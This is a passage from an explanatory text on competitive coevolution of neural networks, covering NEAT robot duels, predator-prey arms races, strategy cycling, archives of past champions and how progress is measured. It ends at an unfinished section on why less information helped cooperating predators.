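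3. The network plays each opponent twice, once from each side of the arena. It gets one point per win and nothing for a loss or for a game without a winner after 750 time steps, so its fitness is between 0 and 24.
4. NEAT breeds the next generation of each population from its own high scorers, and the program repeats the tests.

The species champions are strong opponents, and they differ because they belong to different species. Networks also face past champions, so they score lower if they lose old skills. A network that beats all four current champions but none of the past ones scores only 8 out of 24.

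Stanley and Miikkulainen did 33 runs, 13 with growing networks and 20 with networks that did not grow. Each run lasted 500 generations, or about 6.1 million games, and took 5 to 10 days on a processor of the time. Both populations had a fixed size and the same selection rules, so neither could go extinct, and the life-dinner principle did not apply.

### The robot duel

In each game, two simulated wheeled robots start on opposite sides of an arena, facing away from each other. Nine pieces of food lie between them in a symmetrical pattern. The robots gain energy by eating and lose it by driving or turning. When they collide, the robot with more energy wins.

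The network receives five readings for food, five for the opponent, one for nearby walls and one for the difference in energy between the two robots. Its three outputs control turning left, turning right and driving forward. Its connections can form loops, which let it keep some information about the recent past, such as where the opponent was a moment ago.

Energy has a different role here than in the food worlds. The robots always have enough to last the whole game, so none can starve, and all that matters is which one has more when they meet. A robot uses no energy while standing still, but its opponent uses some with every movement, so a robot that is behind can catch up by waiting, though whether this works depends on what the opponent does. Long trips for food are risky because they use energy and time. At full speed, a robot covers about 1,000 units in a game, and the arena is 600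 units wide.

### Altering a strategy and elaborating it

Suppose a robot escapes by going left, and its opponents evolve to block the left. Evolution can alter the robot's strategy so that it goes right instead, but then it can no longer go left, and opponents that block the right will beat it. Evolution can also elaborate the strategy, so that the robot can go right as well as left. Stanley and Miikkulainen argued that an arms race requires elaboration, since altered strategies just replace one another.

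They also argued that a strategy is hard to elaborate in a network of fixed size. If the current strategy already uses the whole network, evolution can add a new ability only by giving up part of an old one. A new neuron provides room for the new ability, and NEAT inserts it with little immediate effect, so later mutations can build on a strategy that works.

Growth makes elaboration easier but does not guarantee it. In these runs, each new network had an 80% chance of a weight mutation, which changed all of its weights at least slightly, so the old connections stayed in place but their function could drift. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* says that NEAT inherently supports progress because earlier structures remain in the network. But two thirds of the opponents in the duel came from the hall of fame, so selection also penalized any network that lost its old skills. Every growing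 run used the hall of fame, so none shows what growth would have achieved without it.

### How one lineage changed

Stanley and Miikkulainen followed one successful species through their third run. At generation 100, its best network had no hidden neurons. The robot followed its opponent and sometimes won by bumping into it at a good moment. But it also followed opponents that had more energy, and it missed chances to eat.

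By generation 200, the robot had begun to stop when it had much less energy than its opponent. The opponent kept moving and had often used up its energy advantage by the time it came close. Evolution had produced this improvement only by strengthening the inhibition from the energy sensor, without adding a neuron.

By generation 267, the species had acquired a hidden neuron by crossover with another species. This neuron let the robot switch at once to an all-out attack. The robot no longer had to stay close to its opponent, so it had more time to collect food. It still rested when it was behind. This is the clearest case of elaboration in the lineage. By generation 315, evolution had inserted another neuron between a sensor and the attack neuron, which improved the timing of the attack. The robot now ate and rested at a distance and attacked only when it was sure to win.

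In a game from another run, a network from generation 313 played one from generation 210. Their robots had about the same energy, and the two remaining pieces of food were both far away. The older network's robot took one piece and then set off for the other. The newer network's robot stood still, although this left it with less energy for a while. Because it was closer to the last piece, it still got there first. Its opponent had used a lot of energy on the long trip, so the newer network won. Similar waiting evolved in several other runs.

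Stanley and Miikkulainen called this behaviour "surprisingly deceptive". *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* later went further, describing the robot as faking a move towards distant food, while Miikkulainen's lecture slides of the same title (2026) describe it as faking a rest. But a robot could behave this way without predicting anything about its opponent. It might only need to stop when it has less energy and go for food that is close. To test this, researchers could keep the energy and food readings the same, change only the opponent's recent movements, and see whether the robot still waits.

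Over the 13 runs, the best networks on average tripled their number of connections and grew from no hidden neurons to almost six. Stanley and Miikkulainen checked whether this growth was inevitable by choosing the winner of every game at random in five further runs. These populations contained both smaller and larger networks than the successful ones, so evolution could have kept small networks if they had been better. The check is less informative than the one Yaeger and colleagues made in Polyworld, because it compares the successful networks with the smallest and largest networks under random selection, not with the average.

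### The dominance tournament

A network's win rate can't be used to tell whether its population is improving, because its opponents change too. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore built a list of dominant strategies for each run, using a procedure they called a dominance tournament. The first strategy on the list, *d₁*, is the champion of the first generation. The champion of a later generation joins the list only if it beats every strategy already on it. To decide whether one network beats another, the two play 288 games, covering 144 food arrangements from each starting side.

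This rule keeps circular sequences off the list. If the first champion played rock and the second played paper, both would be on the list. A third champion that played scissors would beat paper but lose to rock, so it would not be added.

The growing networks reached an average of 15.2 levels in 500 generations. Some of these levels could be due to luck, because every generation makes a new attempt. If the champions' strengths only varied at random around a constant average, the expected number of levels would be

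1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8

The actual number was more than twice as high, which is good evidence of real improvement. Networks at higher levels were also clearly better players. A network one level above another won about 50 more of their 288 games, and one ten levels above won about 150 more.

To compare growing networks with other kinds, Stanley and Miikkulainen had the final champion of each run play the strategies on the lists from the growing runs. They measured each champion's performance by dividing the highest level it could beat by the number of levels on the list. A champion that could beat strategies up to the 13th of 15 would score 87%. The last column of the table gives the generation at which growing networks reached the same performance.

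| Networks | Runs | Levels in own list | Performance | Equivalent generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing from no hidden neurons | 13 | 15.2 | 91.4% | 343 |
| Fixed, 10 hidden neurons | 3 | 12.0 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed, 5 hidden neurons | 7 | 13.0 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed, structure of the best growing network | 5 | 14.0 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Shrinking from 12 hidden neurons | 5 | 23.2 | 57.3% | 56 |

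The fixed networks with ten hidden neurons did very badly, but they had 263 connections, compared with 202 in the best growing network. Smaller fixed networks came much closer to the growing networks' performance. The averages for individual runs ranged from 66.1% to 88.8% with five hidden neurons and from 79.4% to 99.6% with growth, so some fixed runs did better than some growing ones. The difference is still statistically significant when each run counts as one observation (p ≈ 0.02).

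*Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* overstates this result. It says that evolution "does not get past the first few simple behaviors" when runs start with the structure of a successful network and random weights. In the original experiment, these runs matched the 193rd generation of the growing runs. Growth gave a useful advantage of about nine percentage points, but that does not mean the fixed networks were stuck at the beginning.

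Part of this advantage could come from the choice of opponents. All the champions played against lists of opponents from growing runs, so the growing networks met a familiar kind of opponent. Testing all the champions against the lists from the fixed runs as well would show how much this mattered.

An arms race can go on for a long time and pass through many levels without producing strong players. The shrinking networks had the longest lists of dominant strategies, and their last new one appeared at generation 444 on average, compared with generation 354 for the growing networks. But each step was small, and the final champions were poor.

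### Predators and prey with several networks each

The robots in the duel had identical bodies and the same goal. In *Constructing competitive and cooperative agent behavior using coevolution* (Rawal, Rajagopalan and Miikkulainen, 2010), the two sides had different goals, and agents on the same side worked together. *The Evolution of Coordinated Cooperative Behaviors* (Rajagopalan, 2016) describes the experiments in detail.

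Three predators hunted one or two prey on a grid of 100 × 100 cells whose opposite edges joined, so there were no corners to trap prey in. All agents moved at the same speed, so a predator that only chased a prey could never catch it. The predators had 150 steps to close in from several sides. Each agent received the positions of its opponents but not of its teammates.

In the version with two prey, the prey team scored 25 points if both survived and 12.5 if one did. If the predators caught both, the prey scored

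12.5 × ρ/150

where ρ is the number of steps for which at least one prey stayed alive. A team that lost its second prey at step 120 would score 10. The researchers had first tried making the prey's score the reverse of the predators', but good evasion did not evolve.

The networks had a fixed size of ten hidden neurons each. They evolved by Enforced SubPopulations (ESP), which keeps a separate population of 100 candidate neurons for each position in the network. The program draws one neuron for every position, tests the resulting network and credits its score to all the neurons in it. Neurons that work well together are therefore more likely to reproduce.

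At first, each agent had a single network. The predators didn't evolve any effective strategy, so the prey had no need to evolve a defence, and no arms race began. Adding hidden neurons didn't help. Rajagopalan suspected that each network was receiving too much information at once and that its neurons were not specialising in different parts of the task.

The researchers then divided each agent's task among several networks. Each agent had one network per opponent, plus a "combiner" network that took their outputs and chose the move. A predator facing two prey had three networks and a prey facing three predators had four, so 17 networks had to evolve together when three predators hunted two prey. This time each side repeatedly developed counters to the other's strategies. The table shows the sequence of strategies with a single prey.

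| Generations | Side that gained | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | Predators | Two block the prey while the third approaches; the prey only flees the nearest predator |
| 75–100 | Prey | Runs in a small circle with one predator behind it while the others wait |
| 100–150 | Predators | Two attack from opposite directions and the third blocks |
| 150–180 | Prey | Waits until both attackers are close, then escapes past the blocker |
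| 180–250 | Predators | Swap attacking and blocking roles during the chase |
| 250–300 | Prey | Sidesteps the blocker |
| 320–360 | Predators | The blocker stays just off the prey's path and moves in at the last moment |
| 400–450 | Prey | Reverses direction when an attacker comes straight at it |

The researchers started from scratch for the experiment with two prey. Many of the same behaviours evolved again, including swapping roles and waiting for the attackers to come close, so they were probably not an accident of one run. By generations 150 to 200, the predators were herding the two prey together and catching both at once. By generations 250 to 320, the prey were scattering in different directions just before the predators reached them.

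Herding is impressive because the predators have to pass up an easy catch, but the researchers encouraged it by scoring predators higher for catching both prey together than for catching them one by one. Scattering is better evidence of what an arms race can produce, because the prey's score did not explicitly reward it.

### Were the later predators and prey better?

The main evidence of progress is that the success rates of the two sides rose and fell in turn, which means that each new strategy worked against the opponents of its time. Rajagopalan does not report any games between early and late teams, so we don't know whether the prey of generation 450 could still escape the simpler attack of generation 125. Rajagopalan also does not report how many times the researchers repeated the experiments.

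*Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* says that the later behaviours "largely subsume" the earlier ones, but reports no test of this. Miikkulainen's slides more cautiously note that absolute improvement is not always guaranteed. The program kept a hall of fame of the best teams, but used them as parents and not as test opponents. Unlike the hall of fame in the robot duel, the scoring did not directly penalize a team for losing an old skill.

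Alternating success is also common in systems that adapt to each other. *PopuLoRA* (2026) reports it for two populations of language-model adapters (small sets of weights added to a large model), one setting problems and the other solving them. At times the problems were too hard, then the solvers caught up, and the lead kept changing throughout training. This pattern can appear when both sides are improving, but also when they are returning to earlier strategies.

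### Does an arms race need growing networks?

The predators and prey kept adapting to each other for 450 generations with networks of fixed size, so new counter-strategies can appear without the networks growing. The networks' organisation mattered more than their size, since adding neurons to a single network did not help but using a separate network for each opponent did. The researchers chose that organisation, whereas in the robot duel a suitable structure evolved.

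The duel results also suggest that growth is not strictly necessary. The fixed networks reached 12 to 14 dominance levels on average, about twice as many as random variation would produce. Growth did improve the final strategies, and it removed the need to guess the right network size beforehand. Stanley and Miikkulainen had to experiment considerably to find that five hidden neurons worked best for a fixed network.

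Changing how robots are tested and selected against opponents can also lengthen an arms race. In *Achieving Long-Term Progress in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2017) reported general progress in simulated robots for more than 50,000 generations, a hundred times as long as a run of the duel. They attributed it to testing robots against very different competitors, keeping robots that did well against difficult competitors, and discarding robots that beat only a few. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods on a predator-prey task and found that all led to long-term progress, but at very different rates.

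In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Coevolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2021) found that predator and prey robots generally evolved more complex behaviour over the generations, but that their performance sometimes improved without any increase in complexity.

To isolate the effect of growth, researchers could let networks grow for 200 generations, then stop adding neurons in half the runs while the weights continue to evolve. If only those runs soon stopped improving, the new neurons would probably explain why the others continued to improve. Comparing growing networks with networks that start at full size cannot show this, because the two also differ in how easy they are to optimise at first.

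Testing Miikkulainen's thesis also requires comparing opponents that evolve with opponents that don't. All 33 runs of the duel used evolving opponents, so they show which networks do best in an arms race but not what the arms race contributes. For predators, the closest comparison is an earlier experiment by Yong and Miikkulainen, in which the prey always ran from the nearest predator. Predators that could not see one another settled into fixed roles as chasers and blockers, whereas Rawal and colleagues' predators, which faced evolving prey, learned to swap roles. But the two experiments also used different networks, and in the earlier one, predators that could see their teammates sometimes changed roles even though the prey never evolved. A fair test would evolve Rawal and colleagues' predators against prey with fixed behaviour for the same 450 generations, then compare them with the original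 predators on prey that neither group had met.

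## Why competition can go in circles, and how progress is measured

Rawal and colleagues' predators and prey kept overtaking each other for 450 generations, but two sides can do this without either getting any better.

Suppose there are only three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A in 70% of games, C beats B in 70%, and A beats C in 70%. If the first generation plays A, the second evolves to play B and the third to play C. The best reply to C is A, so the fourth generation plays A again. Yet each generation beats the one before it 70% of the time, as it would if the population were steadily improving.

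A match between the fourth generation and the first shows whether skill has risen. Here each wins half the games, because both play A. If skill had risen by the same amount every generation, the fourth generation would beat the third in 70% of games, the second in 84% and the first in 93%, according to the previous section's formula for players of different skill.

In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) call this pattern "intransitive superiority" and describe it as a central difficulty of co-evolution. It also occurs in nature. Sinervo and Lively (1996) reported that male side-blotched lizards have three mating strategies, each of which beats one of the others.

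### Cycling, forgetting and loss of contact

Competing populations can lose progress through cycling, in which old strategies return, but also through forgetting and disengagement. Forgetting is the loss of an ability that earlier generations had, whether or not it ever comes back. Disengagement, or loss of contact, happens when one side becomes so strong that it wins every game.

Miconi and Channon describe a clear case of forgetting in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. They evolved two populations of block creatures like Sims's, which competed to end up closest to a cube. They tested each creature only against the other population's current champion. In one run, one population's champion at about generation 110 could beat all 50 champions that they later sampled from the other population's entire history. But a newcomer replaced this champion because it did slightly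 better against the current opponent. The other population soon took the lead by evolving a creature that could beat the newcomer, although the old champion would have beaten that creature easily.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied loss of contact in a game with almost no strategy. Two populations each contain 25 strings of 100 digits, and every digit starts as a zero. In each contest, the string with more ones wins. The "parasite" population has an advantage because its mutated digits become ones three times out of four, compared with half the time in the "host" population.

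In a typical run, the parasites pulled so far ahead that every parasite beat every host. Scores within each population were then identical, so selection had no effect. Both populations drifted back towards the number of ones that mutation alone would produce, about 75 for parasites and 50 for hosts. One such period lasted from generation 250 to generation 500 and ended only when a rare mutation closed the gap.

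Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to reward parasites that sometimes lose. A parasite's fitness becomes

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

where *x* is its number of wins divided by that of the most successful parasite. At λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has the highest fitness, 1. The most successful parasite gets 0.89, the same as one that wins half as often. In a typical run with this rule, the populations stayed in contact throughout and both kept a high number of ones. The formula cannot restore contact once it is lost, though, because *x* is 1 for every parasite if they all win every game. And when Cartlidge and Bullock lowered λ, the populations tended to stay in contact but stop short of the best solution.

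### Robots that returned to old strategies

Nolfi and Floreano (1998) found cycling in every run of a basic experiment in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. They simulated the Khepera, a small wheeled robot, in a square arena 47 cm wide. The predator had a camera with a 36° field of view. The prey had no camera but could move twice as fast, at up to 160 mm per second. Both had eight infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres and gaps in their coverage at the rear left and rear right. Their networks connected the sensors directly to two motor neurons, with no hidden neurons. Evolution set 32 values in the predator's network and 22 in the prey's.

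Each population had 100 networks and evolved for 100 generations, in ten separate runs. Each network played against the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The predator earned a point if it touched the prey within 500 time steps; otherwise, the prey earned the point. The best 20 networks in each population had five offspring each.

Two kinds of predator and two kinds of prey kept coming back:

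| | Prey stays still and flees when it senses the predator | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | Predator has the advantage | Prey has the advantage |
| **Predator waits and attacks at the right moment** | Prey has the advantage | Predator has the advantage |

In every cell, the losing side can do better by switching strategy. If predators chase, prey evolve to keep moving. Predators then evolve to wait, prey to stay still, and predators to chase again. The prey usually switched first. In the best run, they began to move fast at generation 21, stopped at generation 36, and started again at generations 58 and 98. Waiting predators appeared at generation 10, disappeared at generation 38 and were back by generation 57.

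Some prey did evolve a hybrid strategy, circling slowly until they sensed the predator and then racing away. In principle this works against both kinds of predator, but it did not last. In a shorter paper, *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano suggest that the hybrid was less effective against each kind of predator than the strategy specialised for escaping that kind.

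As an invented example, suppose the hybrid escapes 70% of the time from either kind of predator, while prey that always move fast escape 90% of the time from predators that chase and 30% of the time from predators that wait. Averaged over the two kinds of predator, fast movers escape 60% of the time, less often than the hybrid. But as long as all the predators chase, fast movers have higher fitness and replace the hybrid. If the predators then switch to waiting, the prey escape only 30% of the time.

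### Playing each generation against the others

The simplest way to measure progress is with a score that does not depend on the current opponents. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), which models competing language-model agents whose prompts evolve, keeps a separate "reference performance" for each agent and defines progress as the population's average reference performance. A predator robot has no such score because its only task is to catch prey, so its results depend on the prey it faces. Researchers therefore measure progress by having robots from different generations play each other.

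Cliff and Miller's method, CIAO (Current Individual vs. Ancestral Opponents), tests each generation's champion against the opposing champions of all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano used a master tournament, in which champions also play opponents from later generations. A run of 100 generations gives a 100 × 100 grid of pairings. If both sides keep improving, the champion from the later generation wins each pairing, so predators win one triangular half of the grid and prey win the other.

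In Nolfi and Floreano's basic experiment, both sides improved for a while in some runs, but sudden drops followed, and the average over the ten runs did not rise. The robots were therefore changing throughout the run without getting better at beating opponents from the run as a whole.

Master tournaments also help find the best robot, which may not come from the last generation. In *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada evolved physical Khepera robots, with 20 networks in each population. The run lasted 25 generations and took about 40 hours. The best predator and the best prey both came from generation 20.

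The number of pairings in a full tournament grows with the square of the number of generations. Miconi and Channon's run of 500 generations would have needed 250,000, so they sampled about every tenth generation and needed only 2,500. Sampling lost some short-term detail but made the longer trends easier to see.

### Better senses and more varied arenas

Nolfi and Floreano suspected that the prey changed strategy so abruptly because their sensors, which detected a predator only when it was almost touching them, left them little room to improve. They therefore gave the prey a camera with a 240° field of view and left the selection procedure unchanged. Performance in the master tournament rose significantly for both predators and prey, and the arms race continued for longer before any cycling. The prey usually won, so the change did not make the contest more even.

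This result bears on Miikkulainen's thesis because it shows how two constraints, evolving opponents and limited senses, interact. Evolving opponents produced lasting improvement only when the agents' bodies gave them enough information to respond, so relaxing the limit on the senses helped.

A varied environment might also prevent forgetting, by keeping some skills useful no matter what the opponent does. In Floreano and colleagues' experiments with physical robots, the predators temporarily lost the ability to avoid walls, because for a few generations they had reached the prey so quickly that they did not need it. When the prey went back to running along the walls, the predators crashed into the walls. Selection would have preserved the skill in an arena full of obstacles.

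To test this idea, Nolfi and Floreano had the robots without the prey camera compete in five arenas of different sizes and shapes, three of which contained obstacles. Some runs showed clear progress, but on average performance rose only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations. Varying the arena had a much weaker effect than adding the prey camera.

Chance also affects whether an arms race starts. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) reports one in a battle game between two teams controlled by evolved behaviour trees, a kind of branching program. In one of three runs, a rule for attacking the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40% of the red team's activity by generation 16, while the blue team's use of a rule for healing archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither rule became common in the other two runs.

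### Archives of past champions

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed the hall of fame, a direct remedy for cycling that the robot duel also used. The program tests new networks against opponents drawn at random from an archive of all past champions. In the invented example above, if half of the archived predators chase and half wait, the hybrid prey now escape 70% of the time and the fast movers 60%, so selection favours the hybrid.

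Nolfi and Floreano drew the ten opponents from an archive of all previous generations instead of from the last ten. Performance in the master tournament rose steadily and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before but kept them for longer, so evolution could refine them. Robots evolved with the archive tended to do better in matches against robots evolved without it, though by less than expected from the master tournament.

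The archive also has a drawback: recent opponents make up a smaller and smaller share of it. At generation 100, a random sample of ten contains on average one opponent from the last ten generations. At generation 1,000, only about one sample in ten does. Selection then depends mostly on beating opponents that no longer evolve. Nolfi and Floreano point out that animals do not face all the past enemies of their species, so an archive makes the simulation less like nature.

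### Opponents from other runs

In Nolfi and Floreano's experiment where the prey had cameras, the archive again produced a steeper rise in the master tournament. But robots evolved without the archive tended to beat robots evolved with it. The archive had made robots better against the opponents their ancestors had faced, but not against unfamiliar ones.

Nolfi and Pagliuca therefore distinguish between local progress against current opponents, historical progress against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress against all possible opponents. The cycle of three strategies produces only local progress. Nobody can test a robot against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress by testing it against opponents from separate runs. Tests against later generations from the same run also provide evidence, but it is weaker because those opponents descend from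 ones the robot's ancestors faced.

Miconi and Channon's creatures show that a champion's measured success can depend heavily on which opponents it is tested against. Several champions in one population beat every opponent sampled from their own run. Against opponents from other runs, some of these champions beat nearly all and others did much worse. A population from another run also included champions that beat every opponent sampled from their own run, yet it did worse against opponents from other runs than a population with no such champions.

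The dominance tournament that Stanley and Miikkulainen used for the robot duel measures historical progress, since it compares strategies only with earlier ones from the same run. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) therefore lists the duel among experiments that did not show global progress. That seems a little harsh, because the final champions of the growing networks also beat most of the dominant strategies from other runs.

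### Selecting for success against many opponents

Simione and Nolfi's 2019 preprint gives the details of the "generalist" method they had developed to produce global progress. It treats opponents as machine-learning researchers treat data, training on some and checking the result on the rest. Each population has 80 networks, and the two take turns evolving:

1. The program sorts the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which agents they do well against, and picks the best opponent from each group.
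2. For each of these ten opponents, it picks the agent that does best against it. The ten agents evolve for 100 generations, and an offspring replaces its parent if it scores at least as well against the ten opponents.
3. The program tests the 80 original agents and the ten evolved ones against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80 agents. Success against an opponent that usually wins counts for more.

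Suppose an agent's average score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 against the ten training opponents but falls from 0.55 to 0.50 against the other 70. Its overall average then falls from about 0.56 to 0.53. Selection based only on the training opponents would favour the new version, but the last step would rank it below the old one if we ignore the extra weight for strong opponents.

The simulated robots were 17 cm across and moved in an arena 3 metres wide. Their networks had 25 sensory neurons, ten hidden neurons with connections that gave them some memory, and two motor neurons. An energy constraint cut a robot's top speed by a quarter if its wheels had averaged half their maximum speed over the last 20 seconds. Every run included this constraint, so its effect on the arms race is unknown.

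Simione and Nolfi compared the full method with two controls, using five runs of 150,000 generations for each. The "simplified" version chose the ten opponents with the highest average score, without ensuring they differed, and gave no extra weight to strong opponents. In the "vanilla" version, every agent evolved against all 80 opponents, which left none for checking.

A predator scores 1 for an immediate catch and 0 for no catch. With the full method, predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against predators of their own time and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. Both sides had therefore improved a great deal, even though their scores against each other stayed fairly level for most of the run.

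The evidence for global progress comes from tests of robots from different generations against opponents from the final generation. Predators did significantly better than earlier predators until generation 80,000, and prey did better than earlier prey until generation 120,000. Simione and Nolfi describe their result as global progress over more than 100,000 generations, which fits the prey better than the predators. With only five runs per method, the tests could have missed smaller improvements later.

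The simplified version also made progress, but its robots were weaker opponents for those from the full method. The vanilla version showed no lasting progress, even though its agents also faced 80 opponents, so facing many current opponents is evidently not enough. Like the vanilla version, the simplified version lacked the choice of varied opponents and the extra weight for strong ones, but it made progress with the separate checking stage. The lack of this stage is therefore the most likely reason the vanilla version failed, as Simione and Nolfi concluded.

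The environment also made little difference this time. Simione and Nolfi put a cylinder in the middle of the arena, which prey could hide behind and predators could use to trap them. The two versions that had made progress still progressed at a similar rate, and the vanilla version still made no progress.

### Did behaviour become more complex?

Simione and Nolfi measured the complexity of a robot's behaviour by how much its movement changed from one time step to the next:

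c = Σ (|change in forward speed| + |change in turning speed|) / 2s

where the sum runs over all *s* time steps. A robot that drives in a straight line or a steady circle scores close to zero. One that keeps reversing to block the prey's escape scores much higher.

With the full method, complexity rose significantly until generation 90,000 in both predators and prey. With the simplified version, it rose until generation 110,000 but reached a lower level. It did not change significantly in the vanilla runs, where robots also mutated and competed for 150,000 generations, so the increase was not simply a result of time passing.

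Complexity and performance were also strongly correlated across generations, at 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey. Any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The complexity measure also cannot distinguish a useful change of direction from a twitch. Simione and Nolfi considered it suitable for these wheeled robots, whose high-scoring behaviour they had inspected, but not for robots with jointed limbs.

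### Four methods compared

Nolfi and Pagliuca's 2025 comparison used the same kind of robot, but with a larger network that had more memory. They ran each of four methods ten times, for 75 billion simulation steps per run. The 40 champion predators, one from each run, then played the 40 champion prey. The table shows their average scores.

| Method | Source of opponents | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
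| Archive | All past champions of one population | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | Up to 25,000 past champions, after removing inferior ones | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | All past champions of ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Current population, with a check against all 80 opponents | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Archive* did significantly better than the plain archive, which suggests that variety among past opponents matters as well as their number. The generalist method did significantly better than all the others and was the only one whose robots improved in every phase of evolution. With the other methods, robots improved in most phases but sometimes got worse.

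The generalist method's success is better evidence about how engineers can use competition than about what competition does unaided. The method suits Miikkulainen's thesis in that it doesn't require animals to meet opponents from the distant past, but nothing in nature tests every individual against the whole opposing population before deciding which to keep. The comparison also covers only one task, and Nolfi and Pagliuca say that others should test whether the results hold elsewhere.

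### When every strategy has a counter

Even the best robots had weaknesses. One predator evolved with the generalist method was effective against most prey, but it spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. Floreano and colleagues had found many such counters in a much simpler setting. They tried every combination of positive and negative signs for the 22 values in the prey's network and tested the resulting 4.2 million prey against nine champion predators. The average prey did worse against some predators than others, but against every predator, some prey escaped for the entire game.

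Nolfi and Floreano also evolved new robots from scratch against a single fixed champion. In three of their four set-ups, including the one with the prey camera, the new robots soon became almost unbeatable against that champion. The arms race had made the champions better against opponents in general, but they were still vulnerable to robots evolved specifically to beat them.

The remaining set-up provides the most direct evidence that evolving opponents can raise ability. Both robots carried a lamp and could sense each other's light, and the arena contained 13 obstacles. Predators that evolved from scratch against a fixed champion prey failed in eight of ten runs, catching it less than 15% of the time. Predators that had evolved alongside evolving prey caught the champion prey at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs. Almost every early predator scored zero against the fixed prey, so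 there were almost no differences in score for selection to act on. Evolving prey were easy to catch at first and became harder to catch as the predators improved.

This supports the strong form of the thesis, though a series of fixed prey of increasing difficulty might have worked just as well. The advantage was also one-sided, because prey that evolved from scratch against a fixed champion predator became very good at escaping it.

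If every strategy has a counter, cycling may be the best a population can do. In the example with A, B and C, each strategy wins half its games on average against all three, so none is better overall. Floreano and colleagues say that for their robots, "the optimum is always now". Nolfi and Floreano add that when strategies cycle, selection would favour networks that can change strategy after only a few mutations.

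An agent that can change during its own life could do better still. If it recognised which of the three strategies its opponent was using and chose the right reply, it would win 70% of its games against each. Cycling could therefore create pressure for learning. Floreano and colleagues tested several ways for networks to change during a robot's life, and found that predators benefited from changes in a consistent direction, while prey tended to use unpredictable behaviour.

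## Working in teams: roles, shared rewards and signals

A duel shows which network won, but when three predators catch a prey together, the result shows only that the team succeeded. One may have chased the prey, another may have cut off its escape, and the third may have wandered uselessly. The program still has to choose which networks leave offspring, and how it divides the credit affects what evolves.

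### Sharing the credit

A clonal team avoids this problem. All its members carry the same network, so the team's score is that network's score. In a mixed team, the experimenter can either score each member on its own performance or give every member the team's score.

Sharing a reward favours teamwork only when each member's share is large enough. In an invented example, three predators hunt one prey, and a catch is worth 150 points. Blocking the prey's escape raises the chance of a catch by 30 percentage points but uses energy worth 20 points. If every predator receives 150 points for a catch, blocking earns the blocker 45 points on average, so selection favours it. If only the predator that touches the prey receives the points, and this is always a chaser, the blocker just loses 20. If the three predators split the 150 points equally, blocking earns the blocker 15 points on average, which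 is less than the 20 it uses, so selection still doesn't favour it.

Team scoring rewards a predator that wandered about as much as one that blocked the prey. Testing each network with many different partners reduces this problem, because the effects of good and bad partners average out. Suppose a good network adds one point to its team's score, while differences between partners make that score vary with a standard deviation of three points. After one game each, the good network has a 59% chance of outscoring a network that adds nothing. After ten games each with different partners, that chance rises to 77%.

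*Coevolution of Role-Based Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (Yong and Miikkulainen, 2009) used this approach with ESP, which breeds separate populations of neurons. Each of the three predators had its own network, built from its own populations. Each generation, the program assembled 1,000 random teams, so each neuron took part in about ten and received their average score.

They chose team scoring partly because of Tucker Balch's 1997 study of learning robots. Robots rewarded individually all learned the same behaviour, while robots that shared a reward learned different ones.

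### Three predators and one prey

The grid, speeds and time limit were the same as in Rawal and colleagues' arms race, where chasing alone could never catch a prey. But this prey did not evolve, and it always ran directly away from the nearest predator. The predators started side by side in one corner.

Predators that evolved against this prey from the start rarely got close enough to evolve a way of catching it. Yong and Miikkulainen therefore evolved them in six stages, starting with a stationary prey and making it faster and more evasive each time a team mastered a stage. They wrote this series of tasks by hand, as with the syllabus for virtual creatures, but specified only the prey's behaviour, not the predators' skills.

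Yong and Miikkulainen, in *Cooperative Coevolution of Multi-Agent Systems* (2001), had reported a first version of the experiment, with this fitness function:

F = (d₀ − d₁)/10 if the prey escapes

F = (200 − d₁)/10 if a predator catches it

Here d₀ and d₁ are the predators' average distances from the prey at the start and the end. A team that reduces its average distance from 50 cells to 10 scores 4 if it doesn't catch the prey and 19 if it does. The score does not depend on which predator made the catch.

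The researchers compared three ways of controlling the team, with five runs of each. They tested every team on nine starting positions of the prey.

| Control | Generations until a team caught the prey from 7 of 9 positions | Runs that reached 9 of 9 within 400 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all three predators | 231 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate networks that receive teammates' positions | 87 | 5 of 5 |
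| Separate networks that receive only the prey's position | 18 | 5 of 5 |

The central network was at a disadvantage because it had 990 weights, while the three networks in the second row had 330 in total. In the 2009 version, Yong and Miikkulainen gave each kind of network the fewest hidden neurons that worked reliably, and ran each kind ten times. The order stayed the same, but the central network now took only a little over 50% longer than the separate networks that received teammates' positions. Those separate networks took more than twice as long as the ones that received only the prey's position.

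Yong and Miikkulainen call the extra inputs communication and describe each predator as broadcasting its location. But the networks did not control the broadcast, so the experiment tests whether information about teammates helps, not whether predators would evolve to provide it.

### Why less information worked better

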